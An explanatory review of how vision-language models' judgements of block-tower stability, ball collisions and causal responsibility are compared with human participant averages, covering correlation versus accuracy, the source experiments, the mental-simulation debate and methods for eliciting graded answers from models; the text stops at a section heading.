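# Comparing vision-language models with human judgements of physics and causation by correlation with participant averages

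## What is compared when a model's physical and causal judgements are set beside people's?

Psychologists who study intuitive physics, people's quick, untaught judgements about how objects will behave, usually show participants a simple scene and ask what will happen. The scene might be a photograph of a few painted wooden cubes stacked slightly off-centre in front of a white bedsheet, like those in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (Lerer, Gross and Fergus, 2016). Participants say whether the tower will fall. Suppose 70 out of 100 say it will (the numbers are invented), but it stays standing. A researcher then gives the same photograph and question to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. If the model also says the tower will fall, it is wrong about the tower but agrees with most of the participants.

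An item is one picture paired with one question. Many participants and the model answer each item. The participant average for an item is the share of people who chose a given answer, here 70% for "fall", or the mean rating if the question asks for a number on a scale. The ground truth is what physically happens in the scene, regardless of what people answer. For the photographs, Lerer and his co-authors held a pole against the top block, whipped the pole away, and filmed whether anything fell. For computer-drawn towers, a physics simulator computes the ground truth.

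Questions about causation fit the same scheme, but many of them require a counterfactual judgement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, two balls collide near a gate, and the participant judges whether ball B would have gone through if ball A had not been there. Another example shows a pyramid of blocks, one of them red, with the question "If the red block was not there, would any other blocks fall?" These items can also have a ground truth, since a simulator can rerun the scene without the ball or the block, but nobody looking at the picture sees the result.

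### Right about the tower, or right about the people

People are not very good at these tasks. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed 100 of the tower photographs to 107 people and paid them a penny for each correct answer. Their average accuracy was 65.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a later study with computer-drawn scenes, reports human accuracy of 63% for towers and 72% for the red-block pyramids.

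A judge who knew every outcome would therefore contradict about a third of the answers people gave to the photographs. If the judge instead answered each photograph the way a randomly chosen participant would, it would be right about 66% of the time, a mediocre score for accuracy. No judge can fully match both the physical outcomes and people's answers.

Some of the people's errors may come from flaws in the cubes rather than from faulty reasoning. Lerer and colleagues noted that small manufacturing flaws added some randomness to whether a stack stood, and such flaws may not show in a photograph. The photographs are also hard for models. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) describes a model that, after training on computer-drawn towers, judged 94% of new drawn towers correctly but only 60% of the photographs, though some of that drop presumably comes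 from the change in how the images look.

### Correlation, with a sketch

Researchers score a model against physical truth by counting its correct answers. To score it against people, they usually calculate the correlation, across items, between the model's answers and the participant averages. On a chart with one dot per item, a dot's horizontal position could show the share of people who said "fall", and its height how strongly the model favoured "fall". The correlation is close to 1 if the dots lie near a rising straight line, near 0 if they are scattered with no trend, and negative if they slope downwards, with −1 as the limit. Many papers report the square of the correlation, R², so a correlation of 0.7 becomes an R² of 0.49.

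The table uses six invented towers to show how far this score can differ from accuracy. The last three columns give each judge's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the tower will fall.

| Tower | People saying "fall" | What happened | Judge who knows the outcome | Imitator | Eccentric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | stood | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 30% | stood | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 35% | fell | 100 | 30 | 90 |
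| 4 | 65% | stood | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 | 75% | fell | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 6 | 90% | fell | 100 | 80 | 10 |

Count anything above 50 as "fall", and the imitator and the eccentric each get four towers right out of six. On accuracy they are indistinguishable, and both are close to the average person, who gets 65% here. But the imitator goes wrong on towers 3 and 4, where most people went wrong, while the eccentric misses towers 1 and 6, which nearly everyone got right. On the chart, with "o" for the imitator and "x" for the eccentric, the difference is plain:

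```
Model's confidence in "fall"
100 |
 90 |      x       x               x
 80 |                                    o
 70 |                              o
 60 |                          o
 50 |
 40 |
 30 |              o
 20 |            o
 10 |      o     x             x         x
  0 +----------------------------------------
     0         25        50        75        100
           Share of people saying "fall" (%)
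```

The imitator's correlation with the participant averages is 0.996 and the eccentric's is −0.37. The imitator's answers are lower than the people's on every tower, but this barely reduces its correlation, because correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, not their overall level.

The judge who knows the outcome gets all six towers right but correlates with participants' averages at only 0.56. The correlation is low partly because people are wrong about towers 3 and 4, and partly because the judge answers only 0 or 100, and such answers cannot correlate perfectly with graded averages. A judge who also answered only 0 or 100 but sided with the majority on all six towers would reach 0.94.

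The same gap appears in real data. Calabro, Bainbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and convolutional neural networks prioritize similar visual features in intuitive physics*, collected judgements of computer-drawn five-block towers from 500 people, about 73 per picture. They also trained a convolutional network, an older kind of image classifier that doesn't process language, to predict whether towers fall. Its training labels came from a physics simulator and included no human answers. Its predictions nevertheless correlated more strongly with the participant averages (0.72) than with the ground truth (0.51). The ground truth correlated with the participant averages at 0.41.

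The all-or-nothing effect again explains some of this, since the simulator only outputs "stands" or "falls" while the network's outputs and the human averages are graded. It doesn't explain all of it, because when Calabro and colleagues counted plain yes-or-no agreement, the network still matched people on more towers (81%) than the simulator did (68%). People weren't merely guessing either. The averages from one half of the raters predicted those from the other half almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. Because people share their mistakes, a model can be tested on whether it matches human opinion even where that opinion is wrong.

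### Why not just use an answer key?

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* that most tests of AI systems compare the output with a single correct label. They argue for comparing the systems' error patterns, biases and uncertainty with people's as well.

For cognitive scientists, most of the information in people's judgements is in their gradations. The mental simulation hypothesis holds that people judge a scene by running an approximate, noisy model of its physics in the mind. Because of the noise, a badly leaning tower should fall in nearly every imagined run and a borderline one in perhaps half of them. The hypothesis therefore predicts how many people will say "fall" for each tower, and marking answers only as right or wrong discards the information needed to test that prediction. Errors are also informative. Two judges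 can reach the same correct answer in different ways, but if both mistake the same sturdy tower for a shaky one, they have probably picked up on the same misleading feature.

Other questions have no answer key. The supplement to *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* gives the wording of one causal task, which shows a stack of bricks and asks how responsible a particular grey brick is for the others staying on the table, from 0% to 100%. Physics can determine how many bricks would fall without the grey one, but not whether the brick is 40% or 60% responsible. Questions like this are common in the field. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning. The original researchers had reported how accurate people were for only 11 of them, and for many of the others, people's answers are the only standard.

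Agreement with people is not useful in every setting. Someone building a robot to stack crates wants a model that correctly predicts what the crates will do, rather than one that reproduces people's judgements.

### Where the comparison came from

The choice of topics goes back to Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Neural networks had begun to equal people at recognising objects and playing some video games, and the paper's authors asked what such systems still lacked. Part of their answer was two abilities that infants show early, which they called "start-up software": intuitive physics, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. They also included the ability to build causal models, which they regarded as the hallmark of human learning.

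They proposed these as ingredients of human-like intelligence, not as a test. Their two challenge problems were learning handwritten characters from very few examples and learning the Atari game Frostbite about as quickly as a person does. They cared about the ingredients because of the flexibility they provide. Someone who can judge whether a tower will fall can also say, with no further training, what would happen if two of the blocks were glued together or somebody jostled the table.

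Once models could take questions in ordinary language, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave psychology experiments to GPT-3, a text-only model, and treated it as one more participant. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, Schulz among them, applied the method to models that accept images. They took existing experiments on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology, gave the pictures and questions to five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, and scored the answers against both the ground truth, where there was one, and the human data. They opened by asking whether such machines think like people, and answered "Not quite". Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the particular results are now more dated than the method of scoring against both standards.

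### Three different claims

"The model performs like people" can mean that it is right as often as they are, that it gives the same answers to the same items, or that it reaches its answers in the same way. The evidence can be good for one of these claims and poor for another. PhysNet, the network that Lerer and colleagues built and trained on simulated towers, is a useful example because researchers have compared it with people in all three ways.

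PhysNet judged 67% of the real photographs correctly, comparable to the ten people who judged the same kind of picture, and it beat all ten on computer-drawn towers. But equal accuracy establishes little by itself, as the eccentric in the table shows. Results for current models are similar, and they cover more experiments. In the 11 experiments with accuracy figures, Wu and colleagues found people right 79% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 11 experiments a real gap could easily go undetected. Yet across their picture-based experiments, the best model's fit to participant averages was an R² of 0.58, compared with about 0.95 when one group of people predicts another. Accuracy and fit were still related across the 11 experiments, since the better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers followed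 theirs.

The model-human correlation is meant to capture the pattern of answers. PhysNet's confidence correlated with the share of people predicting a fall at 0.69 on the real photographs and 0.45 on the drawn towers. People's predictions correlated less with the ground truth on the same pictures, at 0.60 and 0.41. So PhysNet resembled people somewhat more than its correct answers alone would explain, although the human average is coarse, since with ten participants it can change only in steps of 10%.

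Lake and colleagues were not persuaded that PhysNet judges block towers the way people do. They granted that it matched people on the photographs and that its confidence rose and fell with theirs, but it had needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer one question about towers of two to four cubes. They were "not sure" whether such a system could ever handle the many other questions a person can without simulating the physics. PhysNet predicts the outcome directly from pixels, without a physics engine. An earlier model by Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum instead runs a noisy physics simulation of each tower. It also follows people's judgements closely, and more closely than PhysNet does by Lake and colleagues' estimate. Both models therefore correlate with human judgements of block towers even though they work in quite different ways, so at most one of them can be working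 the way people do.

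## Which experiments supply the human judgements?

The human answers in these comparisons come from a few related experiments. The pattern goes back to *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013), which introduced a noisy physics simulation that closely matches people's judgements of towers. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested vision-language models, they used Lerer and colleagues' photographs, the heaps of blocks from *Mental Jenga* (Zhou, Smith and colleagues, 2023) and the colliding balls from *Eye-tracking causality* (Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, 2017), rather than the 2013 towers. For their later study of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task), they drew their own towers and pyramids in a simulated setting they call Cubeworld.

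| What people saw | Question | Answer | Items | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn ten-block towers (Battaglia and colleagues) | Will this tower fall? | 1 to 7 | 60 | 13 |
| Photographs of real towers (rerun by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues) | Is the tower stable? | stable / not stable | 100 | 107 |
| Clips of two balls and a gate (Gerstenberg and colleagues) | Did ball B clearly miss, or go through the middle? | 0 to 100 | 18 | 14 (10) |
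| The same clips | Would B have gone through without ball A? | 0 to 100 | 18 | 13 (10) |
| Heaps of blocks on a table (Zhou and colleagues) | How many red bricks would fall without the black one? | 0 to the number of red bricks | 42 | 42 (31) |
| The same heaps | How responsible is the black brick for the red ones staying on? | 0 to 100 | 42 | 41 (35) |
| Cubeworld towers (Schulze Buschoff and colleagues) | Will the tower fall? | yes / no | 120 | 100 |
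| Cubeworld pyramids | Would any other blocks fall without the red one? | yes / no | 80 | 100 |

Where the "People" column has two numbers, the one in brackets is how many people the original researchers kept in their own analysis.

### Will it fall?

Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 participants 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks. Each person judged the whole set six times, and after every answer an animation showed what gravity did to the tower. Despite this feedback, people's ratings didn't improve with practice, and a second group of ten people who got no feedback gave almost the same average ratings (the two sets of averages correlated at 0.95).

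The theory being tested was a specific version of the mental simulation hypothesis. It holds that the mind's model of physics works like a video game's physics engine, which is software that uses a scene's current state to compute its state a fraction of a second later, over and over. The simulation model is built on this idea.

1. Take the true position of each block and shift it by a random error. This stands for an observer who can't see exactly where the blocks are.
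2. Add a small random force, since the observer can't rule out a breeze or a bump.
3. Run the physics engine on the altered tower and record which blocks fall.
4. Repeat many times with fresh errors and average the results.

Battaglia and colleagues used the average proportion of blocks that fell across runs as the output, so a ten-block tower that lost only its top block in every run would score 10%. People often describe the output as the share of runs in which the tower falls, which would give the same tower a score of 100%.

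The share of runs is easier to work out by hand, though, and a two-block tower shows how noise produces graded answers. If both blocks are 10 cm cubes, the upper one topples once its centre passes the edge of the lower one, at an overhang of 5 cm. Suppose the simulation leaves out the breeze and gives each cube's position a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The upper cube then falls in about 10% of runs if the true overhang is 1 cm, 36% at 4 cm, 64% at 6 cm and 92% at 9 cm. In reality the first two towers stand and the last two fall, but the simulation gives fairly similar answers for 4 cm and 6 cm, as people do if the theory is right.

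The position error in this example, 20% of the length of a block's shorter side, is the one that best fitted people's ratings. The best-fitting force was about that of a light tap. With these settings, the simulation's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the participant averages, compared with 0.64 for the ground truth. One tower stood, but was balanced so that nearly any small shift would bring it down. The simulation gave it a near-certain chance of falling, and people judged it one of the least stable in the set.

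The researchers chose the size of the noise to fit these ratings, so the 0.92 slightly overstates how well the simulation predicts people's judgements. They then used the same settings to predict which direction people would say the tower would fall. For 89% of towers, the average answer of ten people was within 45 degrees of the simulation's. Other experiments used blocks of two different weights, or asked whether red or yellow blocks were more likely to fall off a table if someone bumped it, and gave correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. A rival model that predicted ratings from geometric features, such as the number of blocks and their heights, consistently did worse. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in individual answers that a person runs only about three to seven simulations per judgement.

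The photographs come from a set of 516 in Lerer and colleagues' work on PhysNet. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues considered the original human sample too small, so they picked 100 photographs at random and ran the experiment again online. Their participants saw one example and then marked each tower as stable or not stable. Participants could not express doubt in a single answer, so an average between the two options reflects only disagreement among them. On Battaglia's seven-point scale, by contrast, an average of 4 could come from an even split or from everyone being unsure.

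### Two balls and a gate

The collision experiments derive from the psychologist Albert Michotte's displays. In the classic version, one shape moves up to another and stops, and the second immediately moves off. Viewers say that the first shape made the second move, though they have seen only one motion followed by another. In *The perception of Causality in Infancy*, Saxe and Carey (2006) call Michotte's book on the subject a landmark and place it within the larger psychological question of what in the mind picks out some related events as cause and effect.

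Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants 18 ten-second clips in which balls A and B collide and B then goes through a gate or misses it. The clips separately vary how close B came to the other outcome and how close it would have come if A had not been there. Participants watched each clip twice and then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). One group rated the claim that B would have gone in even without A. A second group rated whether A caused B to go through or, if B missed, whether A prevented it from going through. A third group rated only what had happened, using either the statement that B "completely missed the gate" or the statement that it "went through the middle of the gate".

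The second group's ratings were the ones the researchers most wanted to explain. According to one family of theories, people look for a physical process linking cause and effect, such as momentum passing from A to B. According to the other, they ask whether A made a difference. The researchers' counterfactual simulation model belongs mainly to the second family, and its central formula is

P(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

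Here C is the candidate cause (ball A), e is what actually happened to B, S is the information about the scene, and e′ is what would have happened with C removed. The strength of the causal judgement equals the probability that the outcome would have been different. To estimate this probability, the simulation removes A, lets B roll on from the moment the two would have collided, and adds a little random noise to B's direction at every time step. Suppose, for illustration, that B goes through the gate in 80 of 100 runs. If B actually missed, the outcome differs in 80 runs, so people should agree strongly that A prevented B from going through. If B actually went in, the outcome differs in only 20 runs, so people should mostly reject the statement that A caused it to go through.

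The simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the first group's average ratings. To predict the causal ratings, the researchers used the first group's averages in the formula instead of simulated runs, and the correlation was again 0.92. Both correlations are high, but they are based on 18 clips and ten people per group.

The eye movements are better evidence about how people reached their answers. In the groups judging causation and what would have happened, 22% to 23% of eye jumps before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 6% in the group judging only the outcome. Nobody had told the causation group to think about what would happen without A. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) reports later experiments that compared pairs of situations in which the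 same thing happened but something different would have happened without the cause. Causal ratings differed sharply within the pairs, which is hard to explain if people attend only to what actually happened.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave the vision-language models only the outcome and counterfactual statements from this experiment, not the one about causing or preventing. In describing their method, they swap the balls and write that the models judged whether A would have entered the gate. The prompts in the supplement keep the original wording about B, and that is the wording to rely on. The original researchers recruited 40 people and kept the ten in each group with the cleanest eye-tracking data. The samples of 14 and 13 in the model study presumably include people whose eye data were poor but whose ratings were usable.

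A bigger difference is that the models saw still diagrams, with arrows showing the balls' paths, instead of the clips. The diagrams leave out how fast the balls move and when they meet, but they can also make the task easier. People watching the clips had to judge B's heading from its motion, remember it through the collision and imagine the rest of its path. The wobble in the simulation represents their uncertainty in doing this. With a diagram, one can often just extend B's first arrow to the left and see whether it reaches the gate. If a model's answers disagree with the participant averages, the change of medium may therefore be part of the reason. Ratings from people who had seen only the diagrams would help show how much of the disagreement it explains. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues acknowledge that still images severely limited what they could ask, and call video the next step.

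### Taking a block away

Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, writes that counterfactual simulation requires a mental model of the world and the ability to change something in it and simulate what follows. None of this requires anything to be moving. Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to blocks at rest, where one block "causes" others to stay on a table by preventing them from falling.

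The experimenters made the pictures by dropping 19 red blocks and one black one onto a simulated table, letting them settle, and selecting 42 of the resulting heaps. Between 4 and 19 red blocks were still on the table, and removing the black block would make between zero and eight of them fall. One group of participants clicked on the blocks they thought would fall. A second group moved a slider to say how many would fall, and a third rated how responsible the black block was for the red ones staying on the table. The prompts in the later model study call the black block dark grey. In one picture, used as an attention check, the black block stood by itself, so removing it could not affect the others. Eleven of the 42 people in the second group failed this check, as did six of the 41 in the third.

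Using a still picture loses much less information here, because people judged still pictures too. But before starting, they watched at least five animations of blocks tumbling onto the table. These showed them how slippery and bouncy the blocks were, which a photograph of a heap does not show.

This version of the simulation has three sources of noise. It shifts the blocks slightly sideways, as in the tower model. It gives the blocks above the black one a small upward push, because some people may imagine somebody pulling the black block out rather than it vanishing. It also varies the direction of the forces when blocks collide. Predicted responsibility rises linearly with the average proportion of red blocks that fall, so a black block holding up three out of four red blocks is predicted to be more responsible than one holding up five out of ten.

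This simulation correlated with the average predicted number of falling blocks at 0.91 and with average responsibility at 0.79. A rival model that used only visible features of the heap reached 0.78 and 0.69. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a comparison that involves no simulation. The proportion of blocks one group expected to fall correlated at 0.84 with another group's responsibility ratings. This fits their claim that people decide how responsible a block is by imagining it gone.

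In the first experiment's pictures, the average height of the blocks in a heap correlated with the responsibility ratings at 0.71. A model could therefore match people's ratings quite well by rating tall heaps high and flat ones low, without considering the black block at all. Zhou and colleagues noticed this, and for a second experiment they built six arrangements by hand and placed the black block in seven different positions in each. The correlation with average height dropped to 0.07, and their simulation still did better than the features model. The vision-language models seem to have been tested on the first experiment's pictures, because the numbers of participants that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give, 42 and 41, match that experiment. Those numbers include people who were later excluded, but the model study's responsibility analysis has 1,470 data points, exactly 35 people times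 42 pictures, so it apparently left out those who failed the check.

### Cubeworld

The Cubeworld scenes allow the cleanest comparison, because people and models saw the same still images and read the same question. The towers are single columns of two to seven coloured cubes in a plain grey room. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues placed the cubes off-centre at random, within narrower limits for taller towers, so that about half the towers of each height would stand. The evaluation set has ten stable and ten unstable towers of each height. The pyramids have 3, 6, 10 or 15 blocks, one of which is red and never at the top. The question about them comes from *Mental Jenga*, and the set again has ten pictures of each kind for each size. A separate group of 100 people answered each set.

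Taller towers were mostly harder for people. Accuracy was 71% for three blocks and 56% for seven, not far above guessing. For pyramids, accuracy rose from 68% for the smallest to 76% for the largest. Averages for the tallest towers may therefore reflect a lot of guessing, although people can also make the same mistake, as they did with Battaglia's delicately balanced tower.

In this experiment, the researchers collected human answers to compare models against, whereas the tower, ball and *Mental Jenga* experiments tested theories of human thinking. The researchers also collected a single human answer for each of 10,000 further towers to use as training data.

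### Do people simulate at all?

Psychologists disagree about what produced the ratings, even where a simulation fits the averages well. The ratings can be used to evaluate models either way.

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate, but they think simulation is a small part of a larger system. One of their complaints is that most of the newer experiments record only people's answers, and different mechanisms can give the same answers. For example, if someone cuts the string of a swinging pendulum, a physics engine could compute where the weight lands by stepping through the motion, and a formula could give the same landing point directly. Older research had other ways of telling mechanisms apart. In one experiment, participants judged whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another as the gears turned.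 Picturing the gears turning should take longer the further they have to turn, while comparing distances along the rims should take about the same time whatever the angle. The response times largely matched these predictions. The eye movements in the ball experiment, which was published after this critique, also help to tell mechanisms apart, but the tower ratings do not.

Davis and Marcus also point to errors that depend on how the question is put. In a pendulum experiment by Smith, Battaglia and Vul, people did very badly when they drew the path of the weight after the string was cut, often getting even the general shape wrong. They were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. Davis and Marcus argue that because the physics was the same in both tasks, this contrast weakens any theory that people simply consult a correct physical model. Smith, Battaglia and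 Vul, who favour simulation, addressed the contrast in 2018. *Different physical intuitions exist between tasks, not domains* proposes that people have more than one kind of physical intuition and that the task determines which they use. Simulation can then still explain the bucket results, but evidence from one kind of question doesn't automatically carry over to another, even when the scene is the same.

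Ludwin-Peery and colleagues raised a different difficulty in 2020 when they found conjunction errors in physical prediction. People rated two events together as more likely than one of the two alone. A simulation should never produce this result, because every run in which both events happen is also a run in which each one happens. Running only a few simulations doesn't explain the errors well. If people ran a few new simulations for each question, the pair would sometimes seem more likely by chance, but these chance differences should cancel out in an average over many people.

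Researchers who favour simulation have given several replies, one of which is to play down the errors. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* (2024) cites work on some famous mistakes, such as the belief that a ball leaving a curved tube keeps curving. That work attributes the mistakes to the demands of the experiment, or finds that people can make them and still act effectively in the world. Battaglia and colleagues note that even in the early studies of such mistakes, most people usually gave the correct answer. This reply works better for the pendulum than for conjunction errors, which are mistakes of logic regardless of the physics.

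Another answer is to make a weaker claim. Zhou and colleagues cite Ludwin-Peery's findings and grant that people's judgements violate the predictions of certain simulation models. They describe the physics engine as a useful tool for turning their idea into numbers, and allow that people may not represent every object in a scene. Battaglia and colleagues had already found signs that people switch to rules of thumb when simulating would take too much time and precision. In another experiment that Davis and Marcus discuss, people watched a ball bounce around a table and said which of two targets it would reach first. Simulation fitted most of their answers. But when the layout forced the ball to reach one target first, whatever its path, people knew the answer well before the simulation model predicted they would. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*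 (2019), which defends simulation, leaves open whether people turn to this sort of qualitative reasoning when a scene becomes too demanding to simulate.

After these concessions, the two sides disagree only about how much of everyday physical judgement is simulation. The main alternative to simulation is that people learn rules from experience and apply them to scenes that look similar, an idea that *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (2024) traces to research on child development. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table expects a half-supported plate to fall too. Battaglia and colleagues argued that such rules could not cover the variety of scenes and questions people can handle. But according to *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023), rules could be about as flexible as simulation if they concerned general physical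 behaviour rather than particular situations.

Graded answers also don't show whether people simulate or follow rules. *When it all falls down* (2020) argues that physical predictions are probably probabilistic whether people use simulation, rules or a mixture. A person who relies on the rule "it falls if it sticks out too far" will also be unsure about a tower that sticks out by nearly that much, and the average answer of a hundred such people will rise smoothly with the overhang, much as in the two-cube example.

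## How is a model put through an experiment designed for people?

When a hundred people each judge a tower "stable" or "not stable", their answers produce a graded average, but a model that answers once gives only a single reply. Before calculating a correlation, researchers have to decide how to ask the model the question and how to turn its reply into a number. Both choices can change the correlation.

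In the study of five models by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, the median participant took about eight minutes to mark 100 photographs of wooden towers as "stable" or "not stable". Each model received the photograph with the typed question "Will this block tower fall? Give a boolean answer", meaning true or false. "True" means that the tower will fall, so it has to count as agreement with the people who chose "not stable", or the sign of the correlation will be reversed.

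For ratings, the researchers prompted the models to reply with a single number. When they used GPT-4V through its programming interface, they also limited replies to one token, the unit of text (often a short word or a number) that a language model produces at each step. They read the replies from Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2, three small models that anyone can download, and picked out the answers by hand.

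### Four ways to get a graded answer

With invented numbers, each of these methods could give the answer 70% to "Will the tower fall?"

| Method | What the model returns | What it is taken to correspond to |
|---|---|---|
| One numerical reply | "70" | one participant's rating |
| "Yes" and "No" probabilities | 0.56 and 0.24, normalised to 0.70 | the share of people saying "yes", or one person's confidence |
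| Repeated runs | "yes" in 7 runs out of 10 | the share of ten participants saying "yes" |
| A stated distribution | "yes: 0.7, no: 0.3" | the answers of a whole group |

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used single numerical replies for the ball and responsibility questions. This method takes the least computation and works with any model, but it depends on the model using the scale sensibly.

For the Cubeworld scenes, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues instead looked at the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the two numbers need rescaling to add up to 1. The softmax function does this:

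softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If each z is the logarithm of a token's probability, the result for "Yes" is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). With probabilities of 0.56 for "Yes" and 0.24 for "No", that gives 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. The paper's formula puts the probabilities themselves in the exponent. Taken literally, it gives 0.58 for the same example and can never give more than 0.73. This did not affect the study's results, because the study used only the more probable of the two tokens, but it would distort the comparison if someone reused the formula to compare a model's confidence with the share of people saying "yes".

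Even when researchers read a model's answer from probabilities, the model still has to understand the question. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses grammar tests in which Hu and Frank either asked a model which of two sentences was better or directly compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences. The direct comparison often gave better results. The "Yes" and "No" method is like the first approach, because the model is still answering a question about the tower.

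Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per trial in CogGym, their collection of published experiments, and used the mean rating or the share of runs choosing each option. Each run stands in for a participant, although repeated runs vary much less than people do. Ten runs seem to be enough, since Gemma 4 26B's average R² on the text experiments stayed at 0.48 or 0.49 with anywhere from 5 to 50 runs. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which collected models' ratings of words, averaged over five wordings of each prompt. Its authors acknowledge that this average can hide how a model responds to a particular wording.

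To get a stated distribution, Wu and colleagues told the model to estimate how a group of people would respond, instead of answering as one participant. The question is then about people's judgements, so a model could correctly predict that the tower will stand and still state 70% for "fall" because it predicts that most people will misjudge it. Wu and colleagues used these replies to compare the spread of answers, and used the repeated runs for their main correlations.

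### The same answer to everything

In the 2025 study of five models, some models gave the same number for every image in a task, so those answers could not be correlated with participant averages. When asked how responsible the grey brick was for the others staying on the table, Fuyu and Claude 3 Opus always answered 100, and Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 always answered 50. GPT-4V varied its answers to that question, but always answered 100 when asked whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A.

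If a model's answers never change, its correlation with people's answers is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. A correlation of zero would instead mean that the model's answers varied but didn't follow people's. Anyone averaging over several tasks has to decide whether to leave out the undefined results or count them as zeros, and leaving them out can give a model a higher average.

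Nearly constant answers are still a problem in newer models. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of dotted surfaces to models from six open families and asked how steeply the surfaces slanted. People underestimate the slant, but their estimates rise with it. The models mostly answered with the same few numbers, such as 0 and plus or minus 45 degrees. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave only three different answers to 400 test pictures, one of them 208 times. Another, Moondream, sometimes copied the −23 degrees that the prompt gave as an example of the answer format.

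Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the slant from the numerical representation of each picture that three of the models pass to their language component. On new pictures, the formula accounted for 83% to 89% of the variation in the true slant. The representation therefore contained information about slant, and at least part of the failure occurred in turning it into a written number. However, the formula was fitted to 2,000 labelled pictures, which the models did not have when answering the question.

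### Changing the words

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues examined the effect of the prompt in a supplementary analysis. They used the first of three experiments on intuitive psychology, rather than the experiments with towers or balls. In it, an astronaut crosses coloured terrains and may pick up packages. The model has to infer from the route how exhausting each terrain is and how much the astronaut likes each package. There were 26 questions about terrains and 25 about packages.

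The researchers described the scene in two ways, one close to the original instructions and one in terms of squares on a grid. They asked for either a bare number or step-by-step reasoning followed by a number, and tested all four combinations on GPT-4V, its preview version and Fuyu. The correlations with people's judgements varied substantially, and no combination worked reliably for every model. The description close to the original instructions, combined with step-by-step reasoning, gave the highest correlation of all when the task was about packages, but a negative correlation when it was about terrains. Fuyu gave no sensible answers when told to reason step by step.

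Some of this variation may be due to chance, because there are only about 25 questions. An ordinary correlation of 0.4 across 25 questions has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7. The analysis shows that the prompt can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for block towers.

The same supplement has a smaller example from the ball task, where removing the quotation marks around "A" and "B" in one sentence made Fuyu switch between 0 and 100 on some diagrams. The preview version of GPT-4V did so on only one diagram, and Claude 3's ratings moved only between 90 and 100. Even one switch can matter. If a model rates all 18 diagrams 100, its correlation with people's ratings is undefined. Changing one answer to 0 gives it a correlation whose sign depends entirely on how people rated that clip.

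Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be less affected by such details. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Promptception*, where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive to the prompt than the open models were. They tried 61 types of prompt on ten models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy shifted by up to 15% for some models and prompts. But many of these prompts changed the instructions, for example by telling the model to act as a careless student, and a model that follows instructions well should respond to that. They also measured accuracy, not agreement with people.

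A researcher who tries many prompts and reports the one with the highest correlation is using the human answers to choose the prompt. The reported correlation will tend to be too high unless the researcher measures it on items that weren't used to make the choice.

### Can the model see the blocks?

Before asking the main question, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked the models simpler questions about the same picture. For the photographs, they asked for the background colour and the colours of the blocks from top to bottom. The models named the background colour almost perfectly, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 did well on the block colours. Even Claude 3, which counted best, miscounted the blocks in the heaps by more than one on average. Most models had trouble telling which way the balls moved, although the prompt explained the arrows.

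A model that can't tell which blocks are in a tower is unlikely to judge correctly whether the tower will fall, however much it has learned about gravity. Its low correlation with people may then reflect poor vision rather than a poor understanding of physics. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues think poor basic vision explains part of the models' weak performance.

Passing the control questions is weaker evidence. The background in the photographs is always white and the balls always move from right to left, so a model could answer both questions correctly without using the image. (In the ball task, Fuyu always wrongly called the background pink, probably because the prompt mentions a pink gate.) Naming colours also doesn't require seeing how far one block overhangs another, as judging stability does. In later work on Cubeworld, the same group describe the visual and cognitive demands as entangled,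 and propose giving models the physical properties of a scene in symbolic or schematic form. If a model did well with the positions written out but badly with the picture, the problem would more likely be its vision.

### Performance and competence

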